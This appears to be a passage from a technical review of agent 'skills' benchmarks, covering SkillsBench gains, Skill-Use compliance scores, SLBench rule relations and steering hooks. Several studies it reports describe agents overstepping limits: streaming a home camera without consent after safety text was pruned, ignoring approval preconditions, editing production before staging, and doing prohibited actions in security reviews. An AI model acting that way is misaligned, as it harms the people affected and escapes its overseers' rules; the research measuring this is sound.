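The agent passed all 600 runs, but this result is still consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 0.5%, or five failures in every thousand requests. An agent with failure rate p passes all 600 runs with probability (1 − p)^600, which is about 5% when p is 0.5%. Each scenario had only 100 runs, so the same calculation gives an upper limit of about 3% for the failure rate in any single scenario.

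The difference between the SOP's 599 passes and the steering version's 600 could be due to chance. An agent that fails once in 600 runs on average has a 37% chance of passing all 600. The difference between the graph's 485 passes and the short instructions' 495 could also be due to chance. The gap of about 17 percentage points between the short instructions and the two best versions is far too large to be due to chance.

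Liguori works for the company that makes Strands. The hooks also enforce the same rules that the evaluation checks, so some of the improvement is built in. Code that blocks renewals of recalled books will do well in a test of whether the agent renews them. The result is still informative because a blocked agent can argue, loop or give up, and this small model recovered and finished the job correctly every time. The tone scores are harder to interpret because a model judge corrected the replies before the evaluation graded them. If the judge and the evaluation used similar criteria, replies that passed the first would tend to pass the second.

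The steering version also combined several measures, so the test can't show which ones mattered. The 30-day policy probably contributed nothing, because the agent with short instructions kept to the limit in all 100 runs without the policy. The hooks for the status check and the confirmation address the two most common omissions and may account for most of the gain. Liguori would have to remove one hook at a time and rerun the scenarios to find out.

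It would also be useful to test a version of the tool that enforces the rules itself. In the experiment, `renew_book` evidently renewed recalled books for anyone who asked, since the baseline agent did so in all 100 runs. A real library's system could look up the book's status and take the card number from the user's login, so the agent couldn't get either wrong. Steering hooks are more useful when a tool belongs to another company, or when a rule involves several tools. AWS has since extended AgentCore with policies that depend on earlier events in a session, so developers can also enforce the order of steps outside the agent.

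The experiment's figures have been cited more widely than the experiment has been repeated. Strands Agents' *Lesson 7* calls it "a published benchmark", and samfoy cites it to support the claim that hooks offer "100% reliability" and use no tokens on enforcement, although Liguori's steering agent used 44% more input tokens than the one with short instructions. Classmethod's *I tried out the Steering feature of Strands Agents* tests the feature with Claude Haiku 4.5 but doesn't repeat the comparison.

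No independent replication seems to exist, and the Strands Agents blog had listed no repeat with a newer model by November 2026. A repeat would be useful because models have improved a great deal since August 2025. Liguori told SE Radio that frontier models would probably be more reliable on this task but cost much more. If a current model with short instructions rarely skips a step, the hooks would correct fewer mistakes, and a developer would have to decide whether those mistakes are serious enough to justify the code.

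## SkillsBench and how much skills raise success rates

Liguori's experiment tested one model on one job. SkillsBench, a public benchmark for skills, covers 87 tasks and a range of models. In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran each task with and without expert-written skills, and found that the skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. But the gain depended heavily on the task, the model and the harness. A later study found that most of the gain disappears when agents have to search for skills and nobody has written one for the task.

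### The same task with and without skills

The tasks imitate professional work, such as auditing a program's dependencies or counting the days on which rivers flooded. The contributors estimated that a specialist would need more than an hour for 81 of them and more than four hours for 28. The agent works in a container, an isolated system that holds the task's files. Both conditions use the same container, except that one also has a folder of skills. The instructions never mention the skills, so the agent has to notice and open them itself. Automatic tests then check its output, and the run passes only if every test passes.

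Li and colleagues tested 18 configurations, each pairing a model with a harness. Every configuration attempted each task three times per condition, for a total of 9,396 runs. These figures come from the June 2026 version of the benchmark. The first version, from February, covered far fewer configurations, so its figures aren't comparable.

If a skill contained the answer to its task, SkillsBench would only measure whether an agent could copy it. Contributors therefore took skills from public repositories or their own earlier work, and each skill had to apply to a whole class of problems. An automated check rejected skills that contained a task's file names, special constants, expected outputs or exact commands, and a person then reviewed each task. Of 400 submitted tasks, 87 passed all the checks.

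The average gain of 16.6 points is probably larger than an ordinary skill would produce on an ordinary task. Reviewers rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, and Li and colleagues chose skills from the top quarter by quality. The chosen skills average 10.1 out of 12 on the paper's quality scale, compared with 6.2 for public skills in general.

### Differences between harnesses and domains

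All 18 configurations improved. The smallest gain was 4.1 points, for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, and the largest was 25.7, for GLM 5.1. Both ran in OpenHands, an open-source harness that works with many models.

The harness affected the gain even when the model was the same. Claude Opus 4.7 gained 18.2 points in Claude Code but 11.1 in OpenHands, although its scores without skills were within a point of each other. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 24.8 points in Google's Gemini CLI and 19.0 in OpenHands. *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?* (Zhang and Long, 2026), an audit of the benchmark's code and results, offers one possible reason. In 155 of 184 OpenHands runs with skills, the harness listed 48 built-in skills before the few for the task. It listed the same 48 in four of six runs that were supposed to have no skills. But only three models ran in more than one harness, which is too few to establish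 the cause.

Li and colleagues also report the results by domain, averaged over all configurations:

| Domain | Gain (points) | Without skills | With skills | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural science | 28.8 | 42.0% | 70.8% | 14 |
| Media and content production | 24.1 | 23.3% | 47.4% | 5 |
| Cybersecurity | 18.9 | 29.5% | 48.4% | 7 |
| Industrial and physical systems | 15.7 | 23.9% | 39.6% | 14 |
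| Finance and economics | 14.2 | 19.1% | 33.3% | 9 |
| Office work | 12.6 | 40.5% | 53.0% | 14 |
| Software engineering | 11.6 | 37.6% | 49.2% | 16 |
| Mathematics and operations research | 9.7 | 45.7% | 55.4% | 8 |

SkillsBench suggests that skills help most with specialised procedures that are rare in a model's training data, and least in areas like programming, where models have seen plenty of examples. The table fits this explanation, but some domains have so few tasks that the results on one or two could change their rank.

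### Normalised gain

A model that already passes most tasks has little room to improve, so a comparison in points can be misleading. Li and colleagues therefore also report the normalised gain, a measure known from Richard Hake's 1998 survey of physics courses. It is the share of the possible improvement that a model achieved:

g = (pass rate with skills − pass rate without) / (1 − pass rate without)

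Codex with GPT-5.5 passed 46.8% of runs without skills and 66.5% with them. It gained 19.7 points out of a possible 53.2, so its normalised gain, g, is 19.7 / 53.2, or 37%. GLM 5.1 gained six points more, but it started lower, at 32.7%, so its normalised gain is almost the same, at 38%. The average normalised gain over all configurations is 25.5%.

### Grading rules found only in the skills

The leakage checks looked for answers, but a skill can also reveal grading criteria. Zhang and Long found three tasks where the skill contained a grading rule or definition that was missing from the task's instructions.

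In one task, the agent must calculate how far an earthquake was from the edge of a tectonic plate, to within 0.01 km. The result depends on the map projection, the method used to show the Earth's curved surface on a flat map. The instructions don't specify a projection, but the skill does. Zhang and Long ran the official tests on three distances for the same earthquake, about 3,553, 4,153 and 3,878 km, and only the last passed. The first is the distance along the surface of a spherical Earth, so an agent without the skill could fail even with a sensible method.

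These three tasks account for 17% of the total gain in the runs that Zhang and Long analysed. Without them, the average gain falls from 17.6 to 15.3 points. The 17.6 differs slightly from the figure in the main results because Zhang and Long's data covers more configurations. If all three tasks belong to natural science, as their subjects suggest, the other 11 tasks in that domain gained about 19 points on average, compared with 28.8 for all 14.

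Supplying a company's unwritten rules is a good use of a skill, because the agent can't guess which map projection the company uses, just as it couldn't guess the library's 30-day limit. But the resulting gain in success rate doesn't show that the skill made the agent better at geography.

### Small and large bundles

Tasks with one skill gained 18.0 points, those with two or three gained 19.0, and those with four or more gained only 10.1. Gains followed a similar pattern as documentation got longer. They were 19.0 points for the shortest documentation, 21.5 for the next longest group, 14.5 for detailed documentation, and 0.7 for the most comprehensive, though that last group had only five tasks.

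Li and colleagues conclude that focused skills work better than exhaustive ones, and Red Hat's *Building skills for AI agents* (2026) recommends one to three skills per task. The advice is reasonable, but the figures compare different tasks. A task may have four skills because it is complicated, and a complicated task may be hard to pass regardless of the number of skills. Isolating the effect of the number of skills would require running the same tasks with more and fewer of them.

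*SkillJuror* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled experiment on whether it matters how a skill arranges the same knowledge. On 82 of the benchmark's tasks, GPT-5.4 passed 29.0% of runs without a skill, 42.0% when the skill was a single file, and 46.1% when it was a short main file with links to others. Adding the knowledge raised the pass rate more than rearranging it did. The 4.1-point difference between the two arrangements has a margin of error of six points, so it could be zero.

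### Tasks with lower scores

On 13 of the 87 tasks, the average score was lower with expert skills than without. Li and colleagues read runs of these tasks and found three patterns. Some skills prescribed a heavier method than the task needed, some displaced a better approach that the agent would have chosen itself, and some led it to a tool it couldn't debug. The two largest drops were on a task about scheduling exams (7.4 points) and a task about writing a rule to detect stolen data leaving a network. By Zhang and Long's count, the method in the exam-scheduling skill would need about 245,000 yes-or-no variables, while the reference solution uses a much lighter search.

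The drops are small, though the explanations for them are plausible. Each task had 54 runs per condition, so a drop of 7.4 points means four fewer runs passed. Zhang and Long tested whether such differences could be due to chance by repeatedly shuffling which runs counted as having skills. Of the 83 tasks they could test, 30 showed a significant gain and none showed a significant loss.

Skills do seem to harm performance in some cases. Zhang and Long picked combinations of task and configuration that did worse with skills in some runs, then checked other runs of the same combinations. Those runs also did worse with skills, by 6.9 points on average. But three runs per condition are too few to identify which tasks skills harm, unless the loss is about 24 points or more.

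The same noise can mislead a developer who turns off skills wherever the agent did well without them. Suppose an agent passes a task 70% of the time, with or without a skill. It will pass three runs in a row without the skill about 34% of the time, and the developer may then conclude that it always succeeds and doesn't need the skill. On recorded runs, three rules of this kind appeared to raise scores by 1.7 to 2.8 points. None showed a significant gain when Zhang and Long scored them on runs the rules had not used.

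### Skills that agents wrote for themselves

Li and colleagues also tested whether agents could write their own skills. In a first session, an agent studied the task and wrote skills for it, using Anthropic's skill-creator, without solving it. In a second session, a fresh agent attempted the task with only those skills. All three configurations did worse than with no skills at all:

| Configuration | No skills | Self-written skills | Expert skills |
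|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

The losses range from 8.1 to 11.5 points. Li and colleagues examined 12 runs closely to find out why. In ten of them, the second agent never mentioned the skills. In Claude Code, the two sessions shared one run, and on a task about converting a 3D model, writing the skill left no time to solve the task.

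Other skills presented errors as fact. One task is to find the mass of a scanned object, and the agent's own skill stated that the scan's coordinates were in millimetres. The second agent ran the skill's script without questioning this and got a mass that was wrong by a factor of about 1,000. The expert skill includes a warning against this assumption. However, the benchmark's maintainers later changed the test to accept millimetres too, so the example is weaker evidence than it first appears.

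These reasons don't fully explain the losses. An agent that ignores a skill should do about as well as it would with no skill. With Codex and Gemini CLI, the skills were written in an earlier session, so writing them can't have taken time from the task. Wrong advice probably caused part of the drop in those two configurations, but 12 runs are too few to show how much.

Results on other tasks are less negative. *Knowledge or Calculator?*, an October 2026 study of financial tasks, found that self-written skills lowered the average score of Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 0.534 to 0.488 but raised that of GPT-4.1, an older model, from 0.330 to 0.398. *Learning by Doing* (November 2026) built skills automatically from runs that had passed a check. On AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated apps, these skills raised the share of scenarios that GPT-6 Luna passed at its lowest effort setting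 from 50.3% to 72.8%. A model can evidently write a useful skill if it starts from work known to be correct. The agents in SkillsBench had to write their skills before anyone had solved the task, whereas Tan's agent writes a skill after a solution has worked and then tests it.

### Searching a large collection

SkillsBench gives the agent the right skills, but in real use an agent may have to find them among thousands. In *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (April 2026), Liu, Ji and colleagues collected 34,198 public skills and made the search progressively harder. The study uses 84 tasks from an earlier version of SkillsBench, so its scores are comparable only with each other.

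| Skills available | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert skills, with an instruction to load them all | 55.4% | 38.5% | 41.2% |
| Expert skills, agent decides | 51.2% | 38.9% | 31.6% |
| Agent searches the collection, expert skills included | 40.1% | 33.5% | 26.7% |
| Agent searches the collection, expert skills removed | 38.4% | 19.8% | 19.7% |
| No skills | 35.4% | 21.8% | 20.5% |

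Opus's score fell at every step. When Liu and colleagues mixed irrelevant skills in with the expert ones, it dropped from 51.2% to 43.5%, and Opus loaded all the expert skills in only 31% of runs. Searching for skills added more errors, since even the best search method put only about two-thirds of the right skills in its top five results. When there were no expert skills to find, Opus scored just three points higher than it did without any skills, and the other two models scored slightly lower than they did without any.

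Liu and colleagues then had the agent refine the skills it retrieved. It read the task, attempted a solution, judged which skills had helped, and combined the useful parts into new skills before starting again. When the collection included the expert skills, this raised Opus's success rate from 40.1% to 48.2%, recovering almost three-quarters of what it had lost by having to search. Qwen rose from 26.7% to 30.8%, but Kimi fell from 33.5% to 26.7%, perhaps because it misjudged which skills were useful. Improving each skill in advance, without knowing the task, took less compute but raised Opus only to 42.0%.

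The extra attempt at the task, which lets the agent practise, doesn't seem to explain the gain by itself. Opus also got that attempt when the collection had no expert skills, and its score barely changed, from 38.4% to 37.9%. Refinement seems to need good skills to start from, which some ordinary collections do contain. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a general benchmark for agents with no expert skills of its own, retrieved skills raised Opus's score from 57.7% to 61.4%, and refining them raised it to 65.5%.

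### Whether better models make skills unnecessary

Red Hat distinguishes capability skills, which make up for something a model can't do reliably, from preference skills, which record how a particular team works. It expects capability skills to lose their value as models improve and preference skills to last. The claim about preference skills is hard to dispute, because a model can't infer from general ability alone which checks a particular team runs before a release. If the claim about capability skills is right, newer models should gain less from skills.

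Results from four pairs of older and newer models are mixed. The Grok figures come from *SkillsBench* (2026), a leaderboard by Vals AI, a company that tests models. The last row comes from Tessl (2026), which has a commercial interest in skills and used its own tasks.

| Models | Source and date | Without skills | Gain (points) | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 → 4.8 | Li and colleagues, June 2026 | 42.1% → 45.7% | 11.1 → 8.4 | 19% → 16% |
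| MiniMax M2.7 → M3 | Li and colleagues, June 2026 | 18.1% → 29.7% | 16.8 → 23.3 | 21% → 33% |
| Grok 4.3 → 4.6 | Vals AI, November 2026 | 19.3% → 38.2% | 21.3 → 17.6 | 26% → 28% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 → 4.7 | Tessl, April 2026 | 77.1% → 80.5% | 16.7 → 14.0 | 73% → 72% |

The gain in points shrank in three of the four pairs, but the normalised gain fell clearly in only one, and for MiniMax it rose by more than half. The newer models could do more without skills, which left less room for improvement, but skills still closed about the same share of the remaining gap.

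Comparisons like these can easily change with how the tests are run. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 13.6 points in Li and colleagues' runs and 21.2 in Vals AI's, a bigger gap than most of those between model generations. In the financial study, GPT-5.4 at first seemed to gain only nine points from expert skills, compared with 40 for the older GPT-4.1. A scheduling fault had caused 61% of GPT-5.4's skill scripts to report false timeouts. After the researchers corrected for this and three smaller problems, its score with skills rose from 0.520 to 0.680.

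Vals AI's leaderboard also has the most recent scores on the benchmark. On 19 November 2026, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash led with a score of 69.8% using skills, at nine cents per test. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 61.6% at $4.52 per test, Claude Opus 5 scored 60.4%, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 54.1%. The list had no GPT-6 model. The ranking doesn't match the models' general ability, and speed may be one reason. DeepSeek took under four minutes per test while Sol took 13, and about 24% of the runs in the larger of Zhang and Long's two datasets timed out, with or without skills.

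*Learning by Doing* did test a GPT-6 model, and examined whether more reasoning could replace skills. On EnterpriseOps-Gym, a benchmark of business operations, GPT-6 Luna scored 37.9% with skills at its lowest effort setting and 33.3% without them at its highest. Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash showed the same pattern. On τ³, a successor to τ-bench, the same comparison for GPT-6 Luna favored extra effort over skills, 38.9% to 21.6%. Skills still raised the pass rate on τ³ at every effort setting, and in seven of eight combinations of model and effort they increased the number of tasks that passed on all four attempts.

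A skill's gain alone doesn't show whether a model still needs it. The gain is zero if the model no longer needs the skill, but also if the model fails with and without it. In *Beyond Gain*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) therefore measured how well a model did without each skill. When they removed 18 of the benchmark's skills that Qwen3.6-27B seemed not to need, its average score didn't detectably change. Removing every skill lowered the score by 19.1 points. In a larger set of skills, 37% were unnecessary for at least one of four models but not for all of them, so a company that switches models has to test its skills again.

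### What a finished task leaves out

SkillsBench grades only the agent's final output, so an agent that reads a file it had no permission to open still passes if it then produces the right report. Benchmarks that grade the steps separately can show a gap between completing a task and following the required process. In *SkillForgeBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 with skills scored 40.9% for completing tasks and 27.7% for following the required process, both under strict scoring.

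The difference becomes dangerous when developers use task scores to decide which instructions to delete. In *Safe Skill Retirement for Physical Agents*, Zhan, Ma and Haddadi (2026) took 12 skills for devices such as door locks and cameras and deleted every instruction that four models didn't need to complete permitted requests. This removed 94.5% to 97.9% of the text, and the agents still completed permitted requests about as well as before.

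One skill lets a user stream video from a living-room camera only if everyone in the home has agreed. In the tests used to decide what to delete from the skills, everyone had always agreed, so the consent rule looked as useless as an outdated tip. Zhan and colleagues then made the same requests without the required permission or conditions. Agents with the full skills carried out the forbidden action in 38 of 432 tests, and agents with the shortened skills did so in 265. When code checked the conditions just before each action, the agents never did.

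## Skill-Use and whether agents open a skill and obey it

An agent can complete a task without following, or even opening, the skill for it. *SKILL-USE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, August 2026) measures how often agents open the right skill and follow it. The researchers ran eight models in both Claude Code and Codex and recorded every step the agents took on 177 tasks, each of which called for one of 79 real skills. The best combination, GPT-5.5 in Claude Code, scored 0.613 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some models rarely opened the right skill, and even those that nearly always opened it carried out less than two-thirds of what it required.

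### Three measures and a score

The benchmark uses progressive disclosure, so the agent has to decide whether to open the skill. Han and colleagues kept the procedure out of the request and tried to remove every requirement that a strong model would meet without the skill. For example, most models would limit how many requests a web service accepts even without the skill, so adding a limit doesn't show that the agent read it. It is better evidence if the agent sets the limit per user rather than per network address and uses the exact threshold in the skill.

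The benchmark has three measures:

- Trigger is 1 if the agent opened the right skill, and 0 otherwise.
- Compliance is the share of the skill's required actions that the agent carried out, weighted by importance. It is a form of adherence, the share of a procedure's applicable requirements that a run satisfied.
- Boundary is the weighted share of the skill's prohibitions that the agent respected.

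The overall score for a run is

score = trigger × (0.7 × compliance + 0.3 × boundary)

An agent that never opens the skill scores zero, even if it does everything else right. When GPT-5.5 opened the right skill in Claude Code, its compliance score averaged 0.625 and its boundary score 0.723. Weighted at 0.7 and 0.3, these give a combined score of 0.654. Runs in which it missed the skill lower its overall average. The ranking of the models barely changes for any compliance weight from 0.25 to 0.75.

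The 79 skills are stricter than most. Han and colleagues started from more than 105,000 public skills and favoured those with many firm rules (using words such as MUST and NEVER) and with requirements that go against a model's habits. An ordinary skill contains much advice that an agent would follow anyway, so a compliance of 0.6 on these 79 doesn't mean that agents ignore 40% of a typical skill.

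### Missed skills and unfinished procedures

The table shows how often each model opened the right skill, and its compliance on the runs in which it did.

| Model | Opened, Claude Code | Opened, Codex | Compliance, Claude Code | Compliance, Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.2% | 96.6% | 0.625 | 0.490 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96.6% | 83.6% | 0.606 | 0.626 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.0% | 88.1% | 0.638 | 0.626 |
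| MiniMax-M3 | 83.3% | 86.4% | 0.592 | 0.497 |
| Qwen3.6-Max | 44.6% | 68.4% | 0.590 | 0.304 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 33.7% | 70.6% | 0.576 | 0.529 |
| GLM-5.1 | 32.4% | 70.6% | 0.638 | 0.599 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 32.4% | 65.0% | 0.588 | 0.571 |

In Claude Code, GLM-5.1 failed to open the right skill about two times in three, but once it had a skill open, it followed the instructions as well as any other model. Clearer instructions inside the skill wouldn't help it much, because it usually didn't open the skill. GPT-5.5 almost always opened the skill but then left out more than a third of the procedure.

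The harness affects skill use as much as the model does. In Codex, Kimi, GLM and DeepSeek opened the right skill about twice as often as in Claude Code, but GPT-5.5 and Qwen complied much less after opening it. Qwen often opened a skill in Codex and then met under 30% of its requirements. Unlike Codex, Claude Code has a separate tool for opening skills, so a model may do better with the arrangement it was trained on, but Han and colleagues didn't test this.

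Averaged over all runs, every model in both harnesses respected prohibitions better than it completed procedures. One reason is that an agent can respect a prohibition by doing nothing, whereas it has to carry out each required step. The published averages allow a rough check. In Claude Code, when DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi did not open the right skill, they still respected about 64% of its prohibitions, but carried out only about 37% of its required actions. They kept most of the prohibitions without having read them. (The 37% also suggests that some requirements a model would meet anyway got through the screening.)

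Agents complied best with skills for file processing, databases and data science, which usually name a particular tool or format. They complied least with skills for business analysis and software architecture, whose steps involve open-ended planning.

Security and compliance skills were the only category in which agents obeyed prohibitions less well than they followed the steps. They ran the required checks and then did something the skill prohibited. In security work, the forbidden action may often be the natural next step, such as fixing a flaw during a review that is supposed to change nothing. Developers who write these skills have more reason than most to enforce the prohibitions in code.

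### Full text from the start, and larger libraries

Han and colleagues ran each task twice in Codex to see whether agents struggled to find the skill or to follow it. One run used the normal short listing, and the other put the skill's full text in the agent's initial instructions. The full text raised scores mainly by getting models to use skills they would otherwise have missed. When a model used the skill in both runs, its scores were about the same, so having the full text from the start didn't help it follow the skill better.

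The skills that gained most had names that barely describe the job, such as `tdd`, `moltbook-validator` and `structured-autonomy-plan`. Skills with obvious keywords in their names gained little or did slightly worse. A better name and description can therefore recover some of the loss.

In another test, the agent ran in Claude Code with 1, 10, 20 or 30 skills, always including the right one, with the others chosen at random. Most models reliably opened the right skill when it was the only one. They did so less often with 10, especially the weaker models, but going from 10 to 30 made little difference. In nearly all the failures with larger libraries, the agent opened no skill. It chose a wrong one in only a few percent of runs, usually one with a broad description, such as `software-architecture`.

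However, skills picked at random are easy to tell apart. A wrong choice is more plausible for Tan's agent, which has several calendar skills with related jobs. Thirty skills is also a small library compared with the hundreds Anthropic uses.

### Skills opened without need

An agent could get a perfect trigger rate by opening a skill for every request. Han and colleagues therefore wrote 53 tasks that share a topic with a skill but don't need its procedure, and ran six models on them in Claude Code. All six made the same choice on 44 of the tasks. They left the skill closed when a task had a clear sign that it didn't apply, such as the name of a different programming framework. On some requests for documents about the skill's subject, all six opened it needlessly.

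The other nine tasks included writing release notes and a market overview. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each opened the skill needlessly on seven of them, and GLM-5.1 on two. Across the six models, those with higher scores on the main benchmark tended to open the skill needlessly more often. Six models and nine tasks provide only weak evidence of a general rule, but this pattern is what one would expect if models differ mainly in how readily they open skills. GLM-5.1's low count is less impressive because it also did not open the right skill in two-thirds of the main runs.

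Opening a skill needlessly uses a few thousand tokens and may give a short note a format nobody wanted, but failing to open the migration skill could lead the agent to run a migration without a backup. For a risky operation, a description that leads the agent to open the skill slightly too often is probably the better choice.

### When half a procedure is worse than none

Opening the right skill can still hurt an agent's performance if the agent follows only part of it. Han and colleagues took 779 Claude Code runs in which the agent had opened the right skill, and paired each with a run of the same model on the same task with no skills available. They grouped the pairs by the skill-use score. Agents with the skill completed less of the task than agents without it when the score was below about 0.5, and more when it was above that.

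Their explanation is that the agent commits to the skill's tools or format but doesn't carry the method through. Suppose a skill for editing contracts has the agent convert the file to another format, edit it, check it and convert it back. An agent that stops after the edit leaves the user with a file they can't open. Without the skill, it might have edited the original. Han and colleagues also found that skills containing working recipes were more useful than those containing rules about style.

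The turning point doesn't prove that partial compliance causes the damage. If a tool crashes halfway through a run, the agent completes few of the skill's steps and also fails the task, while the paired run without the skill may go smoothly. Sorting runs by score puts these runs in the low group, so skills would look harmful there even if they had no effect. A better test would randomly assign agents either a full skill or one with half its steps removed.

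Cho and Park (2026), in *Skill Following*, avoid this problem by counting every task on which a model retrieved a skill, however well it then used it. They compare each result with the same model's result on the same task without skills. If skills rescued b tasks and spoiled c of the n tasks, their effect is

(b − c) / n

On a sample of 80 short Python problems, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored 15.6 points lower on the problems where it retrieved a skill than it had on the same problems without skills. It still scored 6.2 points higher on those problems than on the others, evidently because it had looked for skills on the easier ones. The result varied across the 17 models, and a few, such as Llama 3.3 70B, gained on most samples. Harm is probably more common in this test than in longer professional work, because short programming problems leave little for a skill to add and each search put up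 to three complete skills into the model's context.

### Why SkillsBench points to a different bottleneck

Han and colleagues identify retrieval, or recognising and opening the right skill, as the main gap in skill use. Li and colleagues conclude in SkillsBench that discovery is usually not the bottleneck. The benchmarks ran different models in different harnesses, so the two results conflict less than they seem to.

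The low trigger rates in Skill-Use come from Kimi, GLM, DeepSeek and Qwen in Claude Code, where SkillsBench ran only a Claude model. In OpenHands, GLM opened one of the task's skills in 76% of SkillsBench runs, DeepSeek in 69% and Kimi in 58%. Their rates in Codex on Skill-Use were similar, at 71% for GLM, 65% for DeepSeek and 71% for Kimi. GPT-5.5 in Codex opened skills almost every time on both benchmarks.

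In some SkillsBench configurations, discovery does seem to be the bottleneck. With Gemini 3.1 Pro in OpenHands, the agent opened a skill in 54% of runs. It passed 69% of those runs and about 34% of the rest, the same as its pass rate with no skills available. About two-thirds of its failures came in runs where it opened no skill. For Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, the proportions were roughly reversed, with most failures coming after the agent had opened a skill.

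In Claude Code, Opus 4.7 opened skills in 68% of runs on SkillsBench and 97% on Skill-Use, so differences between harnesses can't explain the gap. The tasks may explain it, because Skill-Use requests fall squarely within one skill's scope, whereas SkillsBench tasks are long technical problems that a strong model may try to solve by itself. Opus passed about 55% of the SkillsBench runs in which it opened no skill, compared with 43% of runs in which none was available, so it seems to have skipped skills more often on tasks it could already do.

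An agent that solves a SkillsBench task without opening the skill passes, but the same run scores zero on Skill-Use. A developer can ignore many failures to open the skill if only the result matters, but not if the agent must follow a particular procedure.

### How much the automated judge decides

Unlike SkillsBench, Skill-Use uses a language model for part of its grading. Code checks whether the agent opened the skill and whether it met the requirements that leave a clear trace, such as a particular command or the contents of a file. GPT-5.4 judges the rest by answering one narrow yes-or-no question at a time, and it answers each question twice. Under the benchmark's review guidelines, the judge should decide less than 30% of the scored weight.

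Han and colleagues rescored 83 runs three times without changing anything else. A run's score had a standard deviation of about 0.14 between scorings, and the intraclass correlation was 0.53, so about half of the variation in scores came from real differences between runs and the rest from the judge. If the judge's verdicts made up just 30% of the weight, they could move a score by roughly 0.3 at most, and a typical spread of 0.14 would require nearly all of them to change together. The judge's real share of the weight is probably larger than 30%, at least in the rescored runs.

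Random errors mostly cancel in an average. Over 177 runs, a spread of 0.14 shrinks to about 0.01, which is small compared with the gap between GPT-5.5 at 0.613 and Kimi at 0.190 in Claude Code. But GPT-5.5's lead over Claude Opus 4.7, at 0.599, is too small to mean much. The turning point near 0.5 is also less exact than it sounds, because it depends on the scores of single runs. Averaging can't remove a consistent bias, which is possible here because GPT-5.4 comes from the same company as the top-scoring model.

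Some of the published overall scores also conflict with the paper's other figures. DeepSeek's overall score in Claude Code is 0.250 in the main results, but its trigger rate and its score on opened runs imply about 0.20, and the paper's analysis of the weights gives 0.195. GLM and Qwen have similar discrepancies. For these models, the trigger rates and compliance figures are therefore safer to cite than the overall scores.

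### Preconditions and overrides

A compliance score treats a skill as a list of separate requirements, but one instruction often governs another. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SLBench*, tested whether agents respect such relations. They define eight, including these:

- A precondition must hold before an action is allowed, such as approval before sending an email.
- A postcondition is a further step without which the work is incomplete, such as deleting patient files after processing them.
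- An override is a stronger rule that wins when two rules apply, such as a critical blocker that cancels a general permission.
- A fallback applies only after the main method fails, such as undoing a failed deployment.

About 70% of the 5,224 public skills sampled contain at least one of the eight. The benchmark has 86 cases, each with a realistic request designed to lead the agent into a violation, sometimes with mild pressure to finish quickly. In one case, a skill for scheduling jobs requires the agent to report the new schedule's identifier, name, frequency and status. A user asked for an approved job and a short handover file. Codex with GPT-5.5 created the schedule but left its identifier out of the file, much as the library agent renewed the book but sent no confirmation.

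The agents had the full skill from the start, so they couldn't fail by not finding it. They still violated the tested relation in 35% to 70% of cases, depending on the model. For preconditions, the failure rate ranged from 38% with Claude Opus 4.7 to 86% with GPT-5.4-mini. For overrides, it ranged from 25% to 100%, but those percentages appear to be based on about four cases. Agents handled fallbacks much better, with failure rates of 0% to 18%.

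These figures come from a deliberately difficult set of cases, so they don't estimate how often agents fail in ordinary use. The two extremes of the overall range, 35.1% for Opus 4.7 and 70.2% for GPT-5.5, don't correspond to a whole number of cases out of 86, so those models seem to have run on a smaller set than the others. Opus also had the most inconclusive results, at 35%, and GPT-5.5 had none. The grading rule also affects the figures, because it counts a run as a violation if there is any sign of one, even alongside evidence of correct behaviour. In a check on 16 cases, giving priority to evidence of correct behaviour would have halved the violation rate, from 37.5% to 18.8%. Chen and colleagues defend the rule by arguing that violations usually show up in what the agent did, while the favourable evidence is often only something it wrote.

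Unclear writing is part of the cause. Three people read 12 of the skills involved in violations and agreed on the safe action every time. But when the researchers rewrote those skills to make the conditions and priorities more prominent, GPT-5.5's violations fell from 11 cases to 5. In a separate test on 11 violations, they left the skills unchanged but had the agent write a checklist of conditions before starting and review it before finishing, and violations fell to 4. Some of this improvement may be luck, since the agent had already failed nearly all of these cases, and a second attempt sometimes succeeds without any change.

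Preconditions were among the hardest to fix. Two of the three in the checklist test still failed, and after the rewriting, an agent still edited production files before testing the change in staging. If the test in staging leaves a record, a hook like those in the library experiment could enforce this order.

### Training models to choose and use skills

Developers can also change the model or add a trained component to it. Most of this work uses reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training raises the probability of the choices that earned a high reward.

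*Skill-R1* sounds like a method for training agents to follow skills, but it trains a writer of skills. Vishe, Surana and colleagues (2026), in *Skill-R1*, left the agent's model, GPT-4o-mini, unchanged and trained a small second model, Qwen3-4B, to revise the skill. The agent attempts a task several times, a checker scores the attempts, and the writer uses the results to produce a new version. The training signal for attempt i with version g of the skill is

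A = (r_i − r̄_g) + λ(r̄_g − r̄_{g−1})

where r_i is the attempt's reward, r̄_g is the average reward with this version, r̄_{g−1} is the average with the previous version, and λ sets how much an improvement between versions counts.

On GAIA, a benchmark of multi-step research questions, the agent's score rose from 6.1% without skills to 41.8%. On WebWalker, which tests web navigation, it rose from 2% to 26%. Much of this gain comes from repeated attempts at the same question with the checker's feedback, which the agent without skills didn't get. With an untrained writer in the same loop, the scores were 30.9% and 19%, so training the writer added about 11 and 7 points.

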